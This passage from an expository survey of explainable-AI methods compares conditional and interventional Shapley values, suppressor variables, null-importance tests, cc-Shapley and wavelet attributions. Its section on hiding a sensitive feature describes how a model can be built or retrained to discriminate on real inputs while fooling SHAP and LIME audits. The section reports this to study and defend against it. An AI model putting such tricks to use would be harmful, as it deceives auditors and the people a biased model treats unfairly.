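Another of their examples shows that a feature's conditional Shapley value can fall even when increasing the feature raises the output. Let $f = 100x + y$, with the rows $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally common. For someone with $x = 1$, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output, but the conditional Shapley value of $y$ drops from about 16 to about −8. Half of the rows with $y = 1$ have $x = 0$ and a very low output, so learning that $y = 1$ lowers the expected output. The negative score correctly describes the data, but a reader could easily take it to mean that $y$ lowers the output.

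Supporters of conditional values can also restate the axioms in their favor. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) reads the symmetry axiom as requiring equal credit for features that are equally informative about the prediction. If district and income always agree, they are equally informative, and only conditional values give them equal credit. Shapley's theorem can't settle the dispute because it takes $v$ as given, and the two sides disagree about how to derive $v$ from the model.

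If unused features can get credit, someone has to decide which ones to include in the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional Shapley values gave BMI zero credit. Conditional values gave BMI some credit because it correlates with the four features the model used, and the scores of those features fell. When Chen and colleagues left BMI out of the explanation of the same model, only those four features got credit.

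Kumar and colleagues regard this as a serious defect. In the lender's case with perfect agreement, district gets 0.5 if it is the only feature in the explanation, 0.25 if the analyst adds income, and about 0.17 if the analyst adds a third column with the same values. The model and its decisions stay the same. Two auditors who include different columns would therefore report different figures for how much a sensitive feature matters.

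### Setting an input by hand

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a causal argument for interventional values. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number someone enters in the income field. In the world, income and district may influence each other or have a common cause. Inside the program, only the entered numbers cause the output. To find out what the income entry does, we should set it by hand and leave the other entries as they would usually be. Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference writes such an intervention as $do(\cdot)$, and in this case it gives exactly the interventional value function:

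$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The equation holds whatever the causal relations between the real attributes are. The conditional version mixes the effect of entering a low income with the effect of living in an avoided district, because people with low incomes tend to live in such districts. Janzing and colleagues therefore object to attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately. They think KernelSHAP's supposed approximation was already the right quantity.

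Their causal argument is better than their experiments. They used linear models $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$ and took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true contribution of feature $j$. In 1,000 runs on smartphone measurements, interventional values came much closer to this contribution than conditional ones. But for a linear model, it equals the interventional Shapley value, so the experiment shows that the program calculates that value accurately without showing that it is the right value to calculate.

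Chen and colleagues' loan experiment has a similar limitation. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their averages, one by one, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. Chen and colleagues explain that, because the log odds are a linear function of the features, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that results from setting it to its average. The test was therefore almost certain to favor the interventional ranking.

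Still, the interventional value answers a question that an applicant may well ask, which is whether correcting a wrong entry for income would change the lender's decision. In the example it would not, and she can see this from the interventional value of 0. The conditional value of 0.2 would have led her to look for old payslips unnecessarily. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest also comparing her with a reference applicant who has the same age and other fixed attributes. Those attributes then get zero credit, so the explanation covers only what she can change.

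If she earns more in real life and moves house as a result, her district changes too, and the model's decision may change with it. An interventional value leaves that effect out. A conditional value includes the correlation between income and district, but a correlation can't show whether earning more would make her move. That requires knowledge about causes in the world, which Janzing and colleagues deliberately don't use.

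### Inputs that could not exist

The case for conditional values starts with the objection that interventional values can depend on impossible inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accept the original definition of SHAP and try to compute it without assuming that the features are independent. Kumar and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem with assuming independence, in which a model has the features $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3 = X_1X_2$. An interventional value function that keeps the first two and draws the third from another row almost always produces an input where $X_3$ does not equal $X_1X_2$.

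Interventional values rely on running the model on random mixtures of rows, which Frye and colleagues call a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. They argue that this is an uncontrolled way to study a neural network, even when the goal is only to learn how its output depends mathematically on each feature.

Frye and colleagues' outlier test shows how such inputs can distort an explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. For 99 per cent of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. For the rest, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value from the other 15. A program called an isolation forest learned to separate these outliers from the other points without error. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features got the five largest Shapley values. About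 a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two thirds were wrong with the most noise. Far fewer of the conditional explanations were wrong.

The interventional calculation itself creates outliers. When it keeps some of a point's normal features and takes the rest from another row, the two rows have opposite hidden values about half the time. The mixture then looks like an outlier even without any of the five faulty readings, so normal features get credit for the alarm.

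Frye and colleagues call the interventional explanations unambiguously incorrect, which is a slight overstatement. They base the correct answer on how they generated the data, but the forest may not have used the first five features to detect outliers. Still, a person who uses an outlier detector usually wants to know what is odd about the data point. For that purpose, a ranking that puts a normal reading above a faulty one is a bad answer, even if it accurately reflects how the forest responds to mixed rows.

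### When the data matter more than the model

Scientists often train a model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated this with measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, invented a drug response by adding up the activity of those genes and some noise, and trained a linear model to predict it. They used the Lasso, a training method that tends to keep one feature from a group of correlated ones and drop the others. They then ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with conditional values and once with interventional ones. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 true genes.

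The unused features deserved credit here because the Lasso may keep the wrong one of two genes that are nearly always active together, and a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment would want both on the list. Frye and colleagues' test on drug use also supports using conditional values this way, since the values matched the gains in accuracy from retraining. The model in that test classified 82 per cent of the people in the test set correctly, so the match does not seem to require a nearly perfect model.

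Frye and colleagues also averaged Shapley values over a whole data set, so that each feature's average represents its share of the model's accuracy. In one artificial example, a model predicts death from features that could stand for disease severity and treatment intensity, and severely ill patients get more treatment. The conditional average for treatment was positive, but the interventional average was negative, as if knowing the treatment made the model less accurate. This happened because the interventional calculation gave too much weight to combinations of severity and treatment that were rare in the data.

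Chen and colleagues also found correlated genes without using conditional values. They trained an Elastic Net, a linear model whose training method spreads weight over correlated features. Its interventional values recovered about as many true genes as the Lasso's conditional values did. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. Switching models is an option for a scientist who cares more about the data than the model, but not for an applicant who wants to know why a particular model refused her.

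Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional values for explanations that should be true to the model, which they think covers most applications, and conditional values for explanations that should be true to the data. Their experiments are too favourable to each choice to prove much alone, but the distinction accounts for most of the results on both sides. It works less well for the outlier detector, whose user wants to understand both the model's alarm and the data.

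Kumar and colleagues doubt that choosing a value function is enough. In their example the features are independent, so both versions agree. If $f$ is the product of $d$ such features, each with an average of zero, every feature gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. For the input $(10,\,0.1)$ the output is 1, and each feature gets 0.5. Moving the second feature by 0.1 changes the output by 1, while moving the first by the same amount changes it by only 0.01. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. But splitting the credit evenly is reasonable, since neither feature could produce any output without the other. As with the loan applicant in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, the mistake is to read the score as the effect of a small change.

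*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a different objection. It calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no irreducible rule-based explanation, meaning a set of conditions that explains the prediction and contains no unnecessary ones. It proves that an irrelevant feature of a yes-or-no function can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The model may well use a feature that is irrelevant in this sense. The proof shows that two definitions of importance can conflict, as they did for the photograph with two zebras. This counts against Shapley values only if the goal is to learn which rules guarantee the output.

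### Hiding a sensitive feature

The dispute has practical consequences when a firm wants its model to look fair. Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's sex and some formula $\tilde\Psi$ recovers it exactly from the other features. As Frye and colleagues point out, the firm can then replace $f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$ with

$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_n) = f\big(\tilde\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_n),\, x_2,\dots,x_n\big).$$

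The new model has no input for sex, yet it gives every real applicant the same output as the old one did. The interventional value of sex falls to zero, while the conditional value does not change.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalising any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The altered model gave the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the people and was equally accurate. The average interventional value of sex fell to zero, but the conditional values were similar for the two models.

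Frye and colleagues read this as evidence that interventional values can hide a bias. Janzing and colleagues could answer that the explanation correctly showed the model ignoring the entry for sex, as the penalty had trained it to do. But it would be wrong to conclude that a model which ignores this entry treats men and women alike. A conditional value does not settle that question either, because sex would also get credit if the model used only working hours, for example, and these differed between men and women. A regulator concerned about outcomes can compare the predictions for the two groups without Shapley values.

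Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, constructed a more deliberate deception. As Kumar and colleagues recount, their models discriminate on a protected feature when the input is realistic but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The idea is to combine a biased model $f$ with a harmless one $\psi$:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

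Real applicants always get $f$, while the explanation consists mostly of the behaviour of $\psi$. The same trick works against LIME.

This exploits the same freedom as the choice between $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. Let $x_1$ be sex and $x_2$ a feature that always agrees with it. A program that returns $x_1$ if the two match and $x_2$ if they don't returns $x_2$ for every possible input. The code reads a person's sex, but the output does not depend on it, so no method that only runs the program can detect that the code uses sex. The deception is limited if the features agree in only 90 per cent of cases, because the mismatched applicants are then real people, and the firm cannot give them harmless outputs without actually treating them differently.

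Exact conditional values resist this attack as long as the realistic inputs stay the same. In practice these values are estimated, and *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that the estimates can be manipulated. Yeh and colleagues gave a census income model a bias by sex, then trained it to have the opposite bias on unrealistic inputs while keeping its predictions the same for over 99 per cent of the test set. The interventional value of sex became negative, and two estimates of its conditional value fell by more than half. For one of these estimates, however, they altered the network that estimates the conditional averages rather than the income model. The firm could do this if it supplied its own explanations, but an independent auditor would train that network herself.

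Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for proxies without giving credit to unused features. A second classifier receives only the Shapley values from the model's decisions and tries to predict each person's protected attribute. If it does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even if it approves equal shares of both. In the lender's example, this classifier could guess who has a low income from the Shapley value for district alone, so the auditor would discover the connection even though the interventional value of income stayed at zero. The test would also flag the model if the groups differed in a feature that the lender had good reason to use, so someone still has to judge whether the difference is acceptable.

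### Attempts at a compromise

*Asymmetric Shapley values* keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orders that put known causes before their effects. In the lender's example with 90 per cent agreement, if district causes income, district gets the full 0.5 because income adds nothing after it. If income causes district, income gets 0.4 and district, the only feature the model reads, gets 0.1. The result depends heavily on a causal claim about the world, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

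Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability (or, for continuous features, the density) of the input. Their value function replaces removed features with those of one reference input $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

An unrealistic input has a probability close to zero, so the model's output for it hardly counts. In the census experiment, the score for sex fell only slightly after the manipulation. The method also needs only an estimate of each input's probability, which is easier to obtain than the conditional distribution. On a subset of ImageNet, training the network that estimates this probability took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the network that estimates conditional averages.

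But the scores now explain the product of $f$ and $p$, so an unused feature can get credit through $p$. With $(0,0)$ as the reference and 90 per cent agreement, district gets 0.25 and income 0.2. The method can even assign credit when a model returns 1 for everyone. An applicant with the input $(1,0)$ then gets −0.4 for district, only because her combination of features is rarer than the reference. Interventional and conditional values would both be zero.

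Yeh and colleagues derive their formula from a list of axioms, including one on robustness. If two models differ so little that $|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$, their value functions may differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. This also limits the effect of changes on rare but real inputs. Suppose a lender reverses its decision about an applicant whose combination of features has a probability of one in a million. Under the axiom, her explanation can change only very slightly. The axiom therefore rules out any method whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, which makes it too restrictive if the purpose is to explain individual decisions.

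A deletion test on 50 photographs also gave mixed results. Removing the pixels that Yeh and colleagues' method ranked highest lowered $f(x)p(x)$ faster than removing those ranked highest by two other methods. But when the test measured the model's output alone, their method scored 0.549, worse than the 0.504 for ordinary Shapley values with a fixed reference image (lower is better).

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose ManifoldShap in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Two of them had earlier argued for interventional values together with Janzing. ManifoldShap draws the removed features without regard to the kept ones, as before, but discards every resulting input that falls outside a region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

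$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big].$$

The model's behavior outside $Z$ then has no effect on the explanation. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' formula, this one leaves the model's output in its original units. It gives every feature a score of zero when the model always returns 1.

The difficulty is deciding which inputs belong in $Z$. In the lender's example, the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ each have a probability of 0.45, and the two mismatched inputs have 0.05 each. If $Z$ contains everything with a probability above 0.04, all four inputs count as realistic, and the scores are 0.5 for district and 0 for income. If the threshold is 0.06, only the matching inputs remain and each feature gets 0.25. ManifoldShap gives the interventional answer when the data contain enough mismatched applicants to show what the model does with them, and treats the features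 as interchangeable when they don't. That rule seems sensible, but the analyst's choice of threshold can still move an unused feature from no credit to half of it.

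## Why a feature can help a model and yet be unrelated to the target

The lender's model never used an applicant's income, yet an explanation could credit income because it is correlated with district. Conversely, a model can depend on a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a model given a patient's age can subtract the part of the reading due to age and diagnose more accurately. A feature like age, which improves the diagnosis but alone gives no information about whether the patient has the disease, is called a *suppressor variable*.

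The example follows one in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (current version April 2026). The paper argues that an explanation should credit only features statistically associated with the target, and that most popular methods break this rule.

### A feature that contains only noise

Suppose the target $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and so is a noise term $n$, which is independent of $z$. The model takes the features $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$ and returns $f = x_1 - x_2$, which always equals $z$.

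Someone who knows only $x_2$ can predict $z$ no better than chance. Knowing only $x_1$ allows 75 per cent accuracy, because $x_1$ reveals $z$ when it is 2 or −2, which is half of the cases, but not when it is 0. With both features, the prediction is always right.

The average output is 0, so when $z = 1$ the features' Shapley values sum to 1. The table gives both kinds of Shapley value from the previous section.

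| Input | Interventional, $x_1$ | Interventional, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z=1,\ n=-1$ (so $x_1=0,\ x_2=-1$) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $z=1,\ n=1$ (so $x_1=2,\ x_2=1$) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the interventional values give all the credit to the noise and none to the only feature that carries information about $z$. The model is linear and both features average zero, so these values are $x_1$ and $-x_2$. The calculation also uses impossible inputs, such as $x_2 = -1$ combined with $x_1 = 2$ from another row, for which the model returns 3.

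Conditional values avoid such inputs but still don't clear $x_2$. If $x_2$ comes first in the order, it earns nothing, because knowing the noise leaves the expected output at 0. If it comes second, it earns whatever it adds to the prediction from $x_1$. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_1 = x_1]\big).$$

When $x_1 = 0$, the prediction from $x_1$ alone is 0 and adding $x_2$ corrects it to 1, so $x_2$ gets a score of 0.5. When $x_1 = 2$, the prediction from $x_1$ alone is already correct, so $x_2$ gets a score of 0. Over all four possible inputs, the average absolute score for $x_2$ is 1 with interventional values and 0.25 with conditional ones. Conditioning therefore reduces the suppressor's score in this case but does not eliminate it.

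### The association requirement

*Explainable AI needs formalization* states the rule as a condition on the score $e_j$ of each feature $X_j$, where $Y$ is the target:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y .$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The paper calls this the statistical association property and says it is necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of an explanation. A radiologist may reject a classifier because its map marks tissue unrelated to cancer, and a biologist may take a high score as a sign that a gene is involved in a disease. Both assume that a high-scoring feature is related to the target. If suppressors can get high scores, the radiologist may reject a good classifier and the biologist may study the wrong gene.

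Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores of many methods for a more general version of the small case. Both features contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only the first feature contains the target. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights are in the ratio

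$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor gets a nonzero weight whenever the noises are correlated, and this weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Ranking the features by weight and keeping only the top ones therefore doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues prove that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values, partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature, and counterfactual explanations do the same. In the small case with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$, the smallest change that brings the output from 1 to 0 moves both features by 0.5.

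Transparency doesn't help either, because a reader can see that the small model's weights are 1 and −1 and still wrongly conclude that $x_2$ is related to $z$.

Tests of faithfulness don't expose the problem. Wilming and colleagues analyse a deletion test that sets a feature's weight to zero and measures how much the squared error grows. In the small example, deleting $x_2$ raises the average error from 0 to 1, so a map that marks the noise scores well.

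Several methods do give the suppressor zero importance. One, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Another, FIRM, measures how much the expected output varies with one feature when the values of the others are unknown. Both methods score each feature separately, so neither credits the noise for correcting $x_1$.

The association requirement can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is their product. Either feature alone gives no information about the target, but the two together determine it. Taken literally, the requirement forbids crediting either one. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, also use a product of two features to argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough, although Haufe helped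 formulate the requirement.

The proofs cover a linear model with two features. Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the target, and they concede that the correct score is unclear when the relation is weak but not zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* states that suppressors are widespread and suggests lighting and weather in photographs as examples, but it doesn't measure how often suppressors occur.

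### Whether the model uses the noise

The model uses $x_2$, so a faithful explanation has to include it, just as a faithful map of Wilming and colleagues' test images has to mark the suppressors. Changing $x_2$ from −1 to 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 2. If the sensor that records the noise breaks and always reads 0, the model returns $z + n$, which has the right sign only half the time and is 0 otherwise. An engineer told that $x_2$ was unimportant would have had no reason to maintain that sensor.

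Wilming and colleagues distinguish the features that influence a model's decision, here $x_1$ and $x_2$, from those related to the target, here only $x_1$. Their association requirement concerns the second group and doesn't involve the model, so someone could satisfy it just by measuring how each feature relates to the target in the data.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* acknowledges that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, and that most attribution methods try to find those features. It adds that no single explanation can at once serve this developer, a regulator looking for discrimination and a physician worried about misleading features in the data.

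The meaning of "using" a feature is also unclear. Changing only $x_2$ changes the output, but a change in the noise itself shifts $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount and leaves the output the same. The output therefore depends on the value of $x_2$ but not on the noise that $x_2$ records.

A model can use a protected attribute such as sex to correct for bias in another input. Suppose $z$ is 1 if an applicant is suited to a job and −1 if not, $n$ is 1 for men and −1 for women, and an aptitude test unfairly returns the score $x_1 = z + n$. An unsuited man and a suited woman both score 0. If the second input is the applicant's sex, $x_2 = n$, the model $x_1 - x_2$ cancels the test's bias, and its output is unrelated to sex. A regulator who saw a large importance score for sex might order the firm to delete that input, leaving only the biased test. The importance score would be faithful, but it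 wouldn't show whether the model exploited the applicant's sex or used it to correct for the test's bias.

### Stating what would make a feature irrelevant

An explanation is easier to interpret if it begins with a hypothesis that evidence could refute. In statistics, a null hypothesis states that an effect is absent. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) applies this idea to features by defining several ways a feature can be irrelevant, or "null". The table shows how its main definitions apply to the small case.

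| Kind of null | The feature is irrelevant if | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing only this input never changes the model's output | relevant | relevant |
| Marginal | it is independent of the target | relevant | irrelevant |
| Conditional | it is independent of the target once the other features are known | relevant | relevant |
| Risk-based | the best model without it predicts equally well | relevant | relevant |
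| Causal | changing it in the world doesn't change the target | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The association requirement allows credit only for features that are relevant in the marginal sense, while the reply about faithfulness uses the functional sense. Relevance in either sense doesn't make a feature a good target for intervention. The feature $x_1$ is associated with $z$ only because $z$ affects it, so changing $x_1$ doesn't change $z$.

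Common definitions of fairness also differ in this way. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute, which is a marginal null for the output. They interpret individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions, as a functional null. The hiring model above satisfies demographic parity but violates individual fairness.

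Tests of conditional independence answer the question in the third row, which is whether a feature adds information about the target to what the other features provide. One such test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both the feature and the target from the other features and averages the product of the two prediction errors. If the feature adds nothing, the average is zero. In the small case, the best prediction of both $z$ and $n$ from $x_1$ is $x_1/2$. The errors are $(z-n)/2$ and $(n-z)/2$, and their product averages

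$$-\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-n)^2\big] = -\tfrac12 .$$

With enough data, the test would therefore classify the suppressor as relevant. It can also miss a feature that matters, because errors can be related even when their average product is zero.

Another method, called knockoffs, creates an artificial copy of each feature. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but gives no information about the target once the real features are known. A real feature that is conditionally irrelevant is as likely to score below its copy as above it. The method uses this symmetry to limit the expected share of conditionally irrelevant features among those it selects, say to 10 per cent. An ordinary heatmap has no such limit. But only conditionally irrelevant features count as errors, so selecting a suppressor counts as correct.

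To learn about the model itself, a researcher could also test the model's output instead of the target. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional and conditional nulls are equivalent if the features determine the outcome exactly, no feature is redundant, and some technical conditions hold. A model's output meets the first condition by construction, but duplicate columns violate the second. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the model averages them, each is irrelevant given the other, although the model uses both.

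As with the loan applicant's income, a score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Raskutti and colleagues point out that positive and negative effects can cancel, either along the path in Integrated Gradients or in the average that gives a Shapley value.

Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of tumour from 300 molecular measurements on 461 samples, then applied twelve importance methods. Integrated Gradients ranked the protein beta-catenin highly, and the predicted probability changed sharply with it, but the knockoff method gave no evidence that it added information to the other measurements. The average prediction hardly changed with one microRNA, yet the knockoff method gave it high importance. The methods may disagree because they measure different things or because of estimation error, and nobody knows the right answers for these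 data. The paper also uses ten simulated data sets with known answers, but none contains a suppressor like $x_2$.

### Intervening on the other features

Martin and Haufe want to credit features that matter in combination without crediting suppressors. They attribute the suppressor's credit to $x_1$ being a common effect of $z$ and $n$, which causal theorists call a collider. The two causes are independent, but observing their effect makes each informative about the other. If $x_1 = 0$, for instance, then $n = 1$ implies $z = -1$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 by hand removes this connection, because $x_1$ then no longer depends on either cause.

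Their method, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), observes the feature in question and intervenes on the others. For a set $S$ of other features, the importance of $X_j$ is

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(S)\big],$$

and the cc-Shapley value averages this over all sets with the usual Shapley weights. Janzing and colleagues also used the notation $do(\cdot)$, but for setting the inputs of a program. Here it means changing the features in the world, where one feature may affect another or the target.

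In the small case, $x_2$ gets 0 for both inputs in the first table, and $x_1$ gets 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The scores of $x_1$ equal its conditional Shapley values and the suppressor's share is dropped, so the scores for the first input add up to only half of the output. Martin and Haufe accept that their scores generally don't add up to the output, because the method treats the feature under study differently from the rest.

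When the target is the product of two features, cc-Shapley gives each feature half of the target's value. This violates the association requirement because neither feature alone is associated with the target. Martin and Haufe prove that their method meets the requirement whenever every independence in the data follows from the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. The product doesn't satisfy this condition, so the proof doesn't cover it. Crediting both features seems right here, which is a reason to relax the requirement rather than reject the method.

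Their main example is a simulated blood test for diabetes in which patients had eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the formula

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise. The intake averages 60 and is unrelated to diabetes. According to this formula, a patient with a glucose reading of 133 and an average breakfast has a roughly even chance of having diabetes. If her intake was 100, the chance is well below 1 per cent, because breakfast accounts for the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore show that a large breakfast lowers the probability of diabetes, which a reader could mistake for health advice. The cc-Shapley value of breakfast is zero.

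Some other Shapley methods that use causal knowledge do worse on this example. Martin and Haufe report that one gives zero to both glucose and breakfast, and that another still gives breakfast a negative effect. An adapted form of asymmetric Shapley values, which reveal causes before effects, gives the expected result. But it can give zero to a symptom that the disease causes through another symptom, even if both symptoms are closely associated with the disease.

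cc-Shapley measures how much a feature reveals about the target when someone else controls the other features. Its definition uses the best possible prediction of the target rather than a particular model's output, so two models trained on the same data get the same scores even if they use different features. It can help a scientist who wants to learn about diabetes, but an engineer checking a particular diagnostic model still needs to know that the model relies on the breakfast entry.

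Martin and Haufe's method also requires the causal graph. In 3,000 simulated linear systems, they used an algorithm to infer the graph from the data, and the method mostly removed the distortion that comes from conditioning on a common effect. But they write that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge, and the method assumes that no hidden cause affects several of the variables. Each variable must also have the same meaning throughout the data set, as "glucose" does in a table of patients but a pixel doesn't in a collection of photographs.

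## Whether one method can serve images, sound, tables, text and simulations

Martin and Haufe's method suits tables but not photographs. Kutyniok observes that most approaches, by contrast, deal with image classification and score each pixel. A hospital that classifies heart sounds or doctors' letters needs either a different method or one that also works on sound and text.

### Data, models and tasks

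A method is general over *data* if it handles sound or text as well as photographs. It is general over *models* if it works for a decision tree as well as a neural network, and over *tasks* if it can explain an estimated price as well as a label. These three kinds of generality are independent. LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works for any model, while Grad-CAM needs the feature maps of a convolutional network.

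The label "model-agnostic" doesn't always mean that a method works on any model, as it does for LIME. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists plain gradients as model-agnostic. But a decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few thresholds, so its gradient is nearly always zero. The label here evidently means "works on any neural network". Kolek and colleagues make the more exact claim that their framework applies to any differentiable model.

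In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) also want a method to offer explanations in several forms, such as classes, graphs or strings of text. They object that attribution methods can give explanations only in a fixed form, usually that of the input. For example, a user who asks why a photograph got its label receives another picture and has to interpret it.

### Masking something other than pixels

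Kolek and colleagues extend rate-distortion explanations to other data by changing what the mask acts on. They write the input as the result of a function $r$ that builds it from $k$ components:

$$x = r(h_1, \dots, h_k).$$

(They call this function $f$, which stands for the model here.) The mask $s$ keeps or replaces the components, and $r$ then builds the altered input:

$$y = r\big(s \odot h + (1-s)\odot v\big).$$

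The model runs on $y$ as usual, and the search looks for a small mask that leaves the output nearly unchanged.

If the components are pixels, $r$ copies them. The components can also be the strengths of fixed patterns that add up to the image, or the loudness and timing of the pure tones that make up a sound. Kolek and colleagues also allow them to be the entries of the code from which a generative network produces an input. Every altered input is then one the network can generate, which should make it more realistic. But a single entry often has no meaning a person could name, and if the network reproduces the original input imperfectly, the explanation describes the reproduction instead.

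The choice of components can change which parts appear to matter, even when the model and the attribution method stay the same. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. We can also describe them by their average $a = 2$ and half their difference $d = 1$, since $x_1 = a + d$ and $x_2 = a - d$. The table shows the Integrated Gradients attributions for two models, using an all-zero reference.

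| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $a$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$, which detects an edge | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1$, which reads one pixel | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The average $a$ and difference $d$ give a simpler explanation of the edge detector than the pixels do, because its output depends only on $d$. For the other model, the pixels give the simpler explanation because it uses only one of them. The dummy axiom gives the unused pixel a score of zero, but if we describe the same image by $a$ and $d$, the model uses both. So whether a model "ignores" part of its input depends on how we divide the input into parts.

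### Wavelets

The simplest wavelet transform computes averages and differences of neighbouring pixels in small patches, then repeats the step on the averages, so that later rounds cover larger areas. Each resulting number, or coefficient, measures how much of a small pattern the image contains at one place and scale. Other wavelets use smoother patterns.

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) applies the mask to these wavelet coefficients. The method is called CartoonX because an image built from few wavelets tends to have smooth areas with clear borders, like a cartoon. For a photograph of a snail, the mask over pixels marked the inner shell and part of the head, while CartoonX kept the shell but not the head. For a duck, CartoonX showed more clearly than the pixel mask that the classifier used the surrounding water.

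A CartoonX picture needs some care to read. Its final step multiplies the mask by the greyscale photograph's coefficients, so a part that was already black stays black even if it is relevant. A large blurred area takes far fewer coefficients to keep than a large sharp one, so a blurred background may remain in the picture even if it mattered little.

CartoonX changed the output less than the mask over pixels did, and used fewer coefficients. This result is weaker than it sounds because, as Kolek and colleagues point out, photographs already need fewer wavelet coefficients than pixels. Using fewer coefficients also does not mean that a person has less to take in. CartoonX replaces the removed coefficients with random noise, which Kolek and colleagues classify as off-distribution. They base their claim that the pictures are easier to interpret on their own inspection of examples.

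Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, presented at a conference in 2025, use wavelets without masks. Their wavelet attribution method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each coefficient. It works for sound, images and three-dimensional scans, because wavelets exist in any number of dimensions. If $z$ stands for the coefficients and $W$ for the transform, so that $x = W^{-1}(z)$, the chain rule gives

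$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial W^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}.$$

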